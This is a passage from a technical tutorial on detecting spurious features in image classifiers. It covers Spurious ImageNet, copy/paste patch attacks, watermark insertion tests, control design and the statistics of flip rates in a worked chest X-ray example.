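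This design can show a planted fault very clearly, as it did with the network that answered "bird" or "dog" correctly for 97 percent of backgrounds without an animal. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for natural faults of the same kind in ImageNet networks. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can trigger a class label when no object of that class is in the picture.

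To find candidates, they split each class's logit into parts:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

Each $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ is the contribution of one pattern of activations in the layer before the logits. These patterns, called components, come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training images of a class vary most. For every class, a person looked at ten components, each illustrated by a synthesised image, the five training images with the highest contributions, and heat maps. The person marked components that mainly showed something other than the class, and a second person checked the marks. This took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes and identified 322 spurious components in 233 of them.

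These were still only hypotheses, because they rested on synthesised images and heat maps. Neuhaus and colleagues tested them on real photographs, mostly from Open Images, a public collection of 9 million. They found photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds that four networks labelled "hummingbird", and photographs of graffiti that all four labelled "freight car". A few of the feeders had bees on them, so the networks chose "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a correct class, "bee", for those photographs.

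The Spurious ImageNet dataset contains 75 photographs for each of 100 features. A photograph was included only if two people agreed that it showed the feature and not the class, and at least two of the four networks labeled it as the class. This last condition excluded, for example, most of the bird feeders that the networks did not label "hummingbird", so the dataset proves that such errors exist but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

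A small check without the filter gives a better idea of the error rate. Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, buildings along canals and US flags, without using any network to select them. Their own network labelled 6 of the feeders "hummingbird", 8 of the canal scenes "gondola" and 7 of the flags "flagpole". With only ten photographs, six errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent. They had also used this network to find the features, and it did worst of all the networks they tested on Spurious ImageNet, so other networks would probably make fewer of these errors.

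The check also gives some evidence about the mechanism. Neuhaus and colleagues repaired the network by setting the positive contributions of the spurious components to zero, which reduced the errors from 21 of the 30 photographs to 7. Most of the errors, though evidently not all, therefore depended on those components.

The AUC, the score used to compare networks on Spurious ImageNet, can be high even when a network mislabels most of the photographs. It is the probability that a random image of the class gets a higher class probability than a random photograph from Spurious ImageNet. If every real quill gets a probability of 0.99 for "quill" and every page of handwriting gets 0.8, the AUC is a perfect 1, although the network labels every page "quill". One strong network had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" but gave that label to 71 or 76 percent of the photographs without a quill (the paper prints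 both figures). For "puck", its AUC was 0.69, and it gave that label to every photograph without a puck.

Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned to recognise a puck and relies only on hockey players and the rink. The photographs show only that the network can predict "puck" without one in the image when players and a rink are present. Testing whether it has learned anything about pucks would require an image of a puck without those cues, such as a puck on a plain table.

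The labels available to a network also affect the result. The usual 1,000-class ImageNet has no class for flags, so a network trained on it has to give a flag another label, and "flagpole" is a natural choice. A larger version with about 21,000 classes includes both flags and flagpoles. On Spurious ImageNet, a transformer trained only on the 1,000 classes had an average AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.917 for the same design trained first on the larger version. Flags remained difficult even for the second network, so the missing label is only part of the cause.

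A vision-language model can avoid this problem by answering that the object isn't there. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched for photographs in which such models report an absent object. For three models and 380 kinds of object, they found more than 19,000 clusters of similar photographs, containing 950,000 pictures in total. Because the search was designed to find errors, these counts again don't give an error rate.

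### Pasting a feature into other images

An empty meadow differs from a photograph of a cow in many ways. Pasting a feature into an image allows a closer comparison, because the developer can score the same image with and without the feature. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used pasting to test people's interpretations of synthesised patches. They first optimised patches that made a ResNet-50 classify bees as "fly". The patches contained coloured circles, which suggested that a traffic light might have the same effect. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network went from 55 percent confidence in "bee" to 97 percent in "fly".

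This is a real test of the interpretation, because a traffic light has the circles but presumably lacks any hidden pattern that the optimiser might have put into the patch. It doesn't show how often the attack works, because the published examples are the 6 of 50 bee photographs in which the confidence rose most, and the researchers allowed themselves up to ten natural patches per attack.

The same study includes a control that makes failures hard to interpret. The researchers pasted patches covering a sixteenth of the image into pictures of other classes. When the patches were ordinary pictures of the target class, average confidence in that class was only 0.0024, and when they were pieces cut from the centre of such pictures, it was 0.0018. Since even pictures of the class itself had so little effect at that size, a traffic light could fail even if the network did associate it with flies.

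In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) used SNAFUE to automate the search for copy/paste attacks on a ResNet-18. For each pair of a source and a target class, SNAFUE picked 300 real pictures whose activations resembled those of synthetic patches. It pasted them into the 50 validation photographs of the source class and kept the ten pictures that raised the target's probability most. The pairs were either similar, matching each ImageNet class with the five classes the network most often confused it with, or dissimilar, matching ten kinds of clothing with ten objects from road traffic.

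| | Similar classes | Dissimilar classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Patches kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches that worked on at least half of the photographs | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs whose best patch worked on at least half | 963 (19.3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Pairs with a patch that worked at least once | 4,999 | 87 |

The paper reports 19.5 percent for the best patches, but 963 of 5,000 is 19.3 percent. The percentages count patches and pairs, so 6.9 percent is not the chance that a pasted object changes a label. The difference between the columns matters for any experiment of this kind, because a developer who tested a feature only on similar classes would get a much more alarming result than one who tested it on dissimilar ones.

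The comparison patches in this study were pieces of the target class, selected in the same way, and 10.4 percent of them worked on at least half of the photographs. This measures the effect of pasting in the real class, but not the effect of an irrelevant patch. Each patch covered about 15 percent of the photograph, and when two classes are similar, hiding a distinctive part of the object may be enough to change the label. Some successes with out-of-class patches also had a harmless cause, such as a hippopotamus being labeled "Indian elephant" because the patches showed African elephants.

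The program also selected its patches on the same 50 photographs used to measure their success rates, which probably inflates those rates. Suppose 300 patches all have a true success rate of 5 percent. By luck alone, the best of them will typically change about 8 of 50 labels, a measured rate of 16 percent. On new photographs, that patch would succeed about 5 percent of the time.

### Insertions with better controls

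In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) studied Chinese watermarks, which appear on many ImageNet pictures of cartons. They wrote seven random Chinese characters at a random position on each of 998 photographs, and made three more sets with Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. For every class in 20 networks, they measured how well the class's logit separated the watermarked pictures from the originals.

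Latin letters and digits mainly raised classes that naturally involve text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Chinese characters had a stronger effect and raised classes with no such connection, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". An effect of text in general, or of marking up a photograph, would have appeared with all four scripts, so the controls rule out both explanations. Some logits fell, again only with Chinese characters, which looks like an encoded absence.

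Bykov and colleagues used the AUC of the logits, which does not compare each watermarked picture with its original. Suppose a logit varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 3, and the watermark always raises it by exactly 1. The AUC would be only about 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, even though the logit rose in every photograph. Subtracting each photograph's original logit from its watermarked one would reveal the effect.

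A change in one logit may also not change the label. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 classes responded to the characters, and if many logits rise together, much of the rise cancels out in the softmax. But labels do change in some cases. An earlier study that Bykov and colleagues cite found that transparent Chinese watermarks lowered the performance of ImageNet networks by 10.6 percent on average.

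A smaller experiment used a contrast between classes to design an insertion test. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) looked for what makes a network predict "Alaskan malamute" rather than "Siberian husky", and their method returned grass and the tops of human heads. They then pasted a person into the lower right corner of 60 images that the network had labelled "husky". As a control, they pasted a black shape into the same place.

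| Image | Average probability of "husky" | Average probability of "malamute" |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With the person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With the black shape | 0.342 | 0.189 |

Compared with the black shape, the person raised the malamute probability by 0.076, so covering the corner can't explain the rise. But the experiment used only one person, cut from a photograph that the network had labelled "malamute", and the cutout might have included something else that favours malamutes. Testing twenty people from unrelated photographs, and adding a control patch that shows a tree or a chair, would make the claim about people much stronger.

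Pasting leaves edges and odd combinations of scale and lighting. Developers who control the training data can avoid these artifacts by adding an artificial feature to the training images. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) stamps a symbol for each diagnosis on chest X-rays during training, then stamps the symbol for a positive diagnosis on every negative X-ray in a test set. A model that relies on the symbol should do very badly on that set.

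Another option is to change the feature inside an image generator, so that the whole picture adapts to it. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect glasses, and finds that features such as eyebrow height and clothing influence a ResNet-50. Of the edits that influenced the ResNet-50, 86 concerned spurious features and 329 concerned relevant ones. For a transformer, the counts were 113 and 55. But a generator may change several things at once. For example, the one used by Li and colleagues drew a man in nearly every picture of a tie.

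### Images with no correct label

To test a network on unknown classes, a developer needs images that contain none of the known ones, which are hard to find. *In or Out?* (2023) introduces NINCO, a collection of 5,879 images in 64 classes that ImageNet lacks. Its makers inspected every image and removed any in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible. ImageNet-O, an older collection, is less suitable for measuring failure rates because, like Spurious ImageNet, it overrepresents failures. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), networks consistently give ImageNet-O images known labels with high confidence.

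Acceptance means less for such images, because every label is wrong. The network may label an antelope on grass "cow" only because the cow is the most similar animal among its classes. To test whether the grass affects the label, the developer would need to compare antelopes on grass with antelopes on sand.

Herdt and Otero Baguer's main test also uses images without a correct label. For each ImageNet class, they find six activation patterns in a hidden layer that support the class. For each pattern, they take the best-matching crop from the validation photographs. They then stack the six crops into one image and check whether the network gives it the intended label. The table shows how many of the 1,000 stacked images received that label.

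| Network | Small crops, any image | Small crops, rejected images only | Large crops, any image | Large crops, rejected images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 563 | 300 | 941 | 710 |
| ResNet-34 | 343 | 200 | 925 | 654 |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes | 220 | 140 | 728 | 429 |

In the test that produced the figure of 563, the crops could come from images that the network had already given the intended label. A stack of six pieces of basketballs may well be labelled "basketball", which is weak evidence for the explanation. Herdt and Otero Baguer therefore repeated the test using only images that the network had labelled as something else, and the count fell to 300. This is still far more than chance, since a stack unrelated to its intended class would get the right label about once in 1,000 tries. The figure of 563 is not evidence for the contrasts between two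 classes, which the paper tests separately.

The higher figure of 710 comes from a later layer, where the crops measure 74 by 74 pixels instead of 32 by 32. The larger crops cover more than five times the area, so it isn't clear whether the later layer gives better explanations or its crops show more of the object.

Images that the network rejected can still be member images. In the "basketball" example, the six crops come from photographs labelled "balloon", "racket", "volleyball" (twice), "wooden spoon" and "rugby ball", and any of these could contain a basketball. To support a claim about spurious features, an experimenter would have to look at the crops and discard those that show the class. A second set of stacks, made from crops chosen for a different but similar class, would show how specific the explanations are.

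### A protocol

A developer can avoid most of these problems by planning the experiment in advance. For a single suspected feature, the developer could follow these steps.

1. Write down the prediction before scoring any image, including its direction and the smallest effect that would matter. "The mark will turn at least 5 percent more rejected X-rays into accepted ones than a control mark does" can fail, whereas "the mark matters" hardly can.
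2. Use fresh images. Photographs that helped to find the feature, or to choose the best patch, can't also measure how well it works.
3. Choose some images from classes close to the target and others from distant ones, and report the results separately.
4. Use many examples of the feature, and don't take them from images that the network accepts.
5. Insert control patches of the same size, with the same edges and in the same places. Add a few patches that show the class itself, to check that a patch of this size can have an effect at all.
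6. Vary the size and position of the patches, and make sure they don't always cover the main object.
7. Record all the logits as well as the label, before and after each insertion.
8. Remove the feature from member images that contain it, and remove an irrelevant region of the same size from the same images.

The number of examples in step 4 limits how precise the result can be. Pasting the same traffic light into a thousand photographs tests that traffic light many times, but it is still only one example of traffic lights in general. Suppose the developer uses 20 traffic lights on 50 photographs each, and the success rate varies between traffic lights with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average for traffic lights in general has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, however many photographs the developer adds.

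### A worked example

Suppose a developer suspects that a pneumonia classifier relies on a hospital mark. The developer collects 1,000 X-rays that show no pneumonia, carry no mark and are rejected by the network. With the mark added, the network labels 300 of them "pneumonia". With a control mark of the same size and brightness in the same place, it does so for 20. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of

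$$0.30 - 0.02 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{1000} + \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{1000}} = 0.28 \pm 0.03$$

or about 25 to 31 points. The formula treats the two arms as separate samples. Using the same X-rays in both arms hardly changes the margin in this case.

The developer also takes 1,000 X-rays that do show pneumonia, carry the mark and are accepted by the network. Erasing the mark makes the network reject 100 of them, and erasing an irrelevant region of the same size makes it reject 80. The difference is 2 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 4.5, so the mark may matter a little for these X-rays or not at all. Reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 6,300 X-rays in each arm. Without the control, the 10 percent rejection rate would have looked like clear evidence that the network relies on the mark to accept these X-rays, when most of the rejections are due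 to damage from the erasing.

The two results are consistent if X-rays with pneumonia contain other evidence that is enough without the mark. That evidence could be the disease itself or a second hospital mark, as in the earlier cases of redundant evidence. The fault is serious either way, because healthy patients whose X-rays carry the mark may get a false diagnosis.

Other results would call for other readings. In this table, "high" and "low" refer to the effect after subtracting the control.

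| Insertion | Removal | Most likely reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The mark can trigger acceptance, and many members depend on it | The mark was inserted or erased together with something else |
| High | Low | The mark can trigger acceptance, but members have enough other evidence | Traces of the mark remained after erasing |
| Low | High | Members need the mark, but it works only together with other evidence | Erasing the mark also damaged evidence of the disease |
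| Low | Low | The mark has no large effect on the tested images | The inserted mark was too small or in the wrong place |

A network that accepts only cows on grass would give the low-high result. It rejects both the empty meadow and the cow on the beach, so grass is necessary but not sufficient for it to accept an image.

Low results from both adding and erasing a mark don't prove that the network ignores it, even if the developer made no mistakes. Suppose the network answers "pneumonia" when it finds a shadow on the lung together with either of two marks. Adding one mark to a healthy X-ray doesn't change the answer, because there is no shadow. Erasing one mark from an X-ray with a shadow and both marks doesn't change it either, because the other mark is still there. To detect that the network uses the mark, the developer would have to add it to X-rays with a shadow and no marks, or erase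 both marks together.

### How to read 30 percent, and how to read zero

The flip rate depends on how close each X-ray already was to being labeled pneumonia, as well as on the mark's effect, so a flip rate of 30 percent doesn't mean that the mark supplies 30 percent of the evidence. Suppose the mark raises the pneumonia logit by exactly 3, relative to its strongest rival, on every X-ray. It will then flip only the X-rays on which pneumonia was less than 3 behind. If 300 of the 1,000 were that close, the flip rate is 30 percent, although the mark has the same effect on all 1,000. Only the logits, not the labels, would show that the effect is the same. With a different sample of X-rays, the same mark might flip 5 percent or 80 percent.

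A known cause can also have a modest flip rate. Casper and colleagues planted 12 faults in a network. The four triggers that were ordinary objects changed the label on only 31 to 43 percent of pictures, while the four patch triggers did so on 92 to 98 percent. A developer who dismissed everything below 50 percent would have missed all four object triggers.

If the mark flips none of the 1,000 X-rays, the true rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no flips is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which stays above 5 percent until $p$ reaches about 0.003. The result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 errors in a million similar X-rays. With 50 images, the number that SNAFUE used for each class, the limit would be nearly 6 percent. These limits apply only to X-rays like those in the sample, so finding no flips at one hospital is weak evidence about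 the rate at another with a different scanner.

### From flips to explanations

In the worked example, the developer can conclude that adding the hospital's mark causes some rejected X-rays to be accepted, within the tested range of sizes, positions and patients. The developer can attribute this effect to the mark's shape because the control mark differed only in shape.

The experiment also refutes the rules that the network accepts every X-ray with this mark and that it accepts only X-rays that show pneumonia. The network still rejected 700 X-rays with the mark, and it accepted 300 X-rays that did not show pneumonia. A single well-checked X-ray would be enough to refute either rule, but testing a claim such as "the mark usually raises the pneumonia logit" requires averaging over a fair sample.

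The network doesn't necessarily accept members because of the mark. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier of a type that predates deep networks, trained on a public collection with 20 classes. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner, written as a line of text. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's answer "horse", and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". But cutting out the tag made practically no difference to a deep network trained on the same pictures.

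Inserting and removing the tag gave consistent results in this case, but the tag can't be the whole explanation. Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so if the classifier recognised any of those, it must have used something else. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heat maps of horse pictures by similarity, they found four strategies. Two involved the tag, one relied on the horse and its rider, and one relied on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. A classifier trained on pictures with the tags removed might therefore still label a hurdle as a horse.

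A flip also doesn't show how the patch changed the prediction. The traffic light could have turned the bee into a "fly" by raising the fly logit, by lowering the bee logit, or by covering something that had counted against "fly". The recorded logits distinguish between the first two possibilities, and moving the patch to an empty corner helps test the third. To learn which parts of the network produce the effect, a developer has to change those parts and repeat the insertion. Neuhaus and colleagues did this when they switched off the components for bird feeders and found that the network still labelled three of ten feeders "hummingbird".
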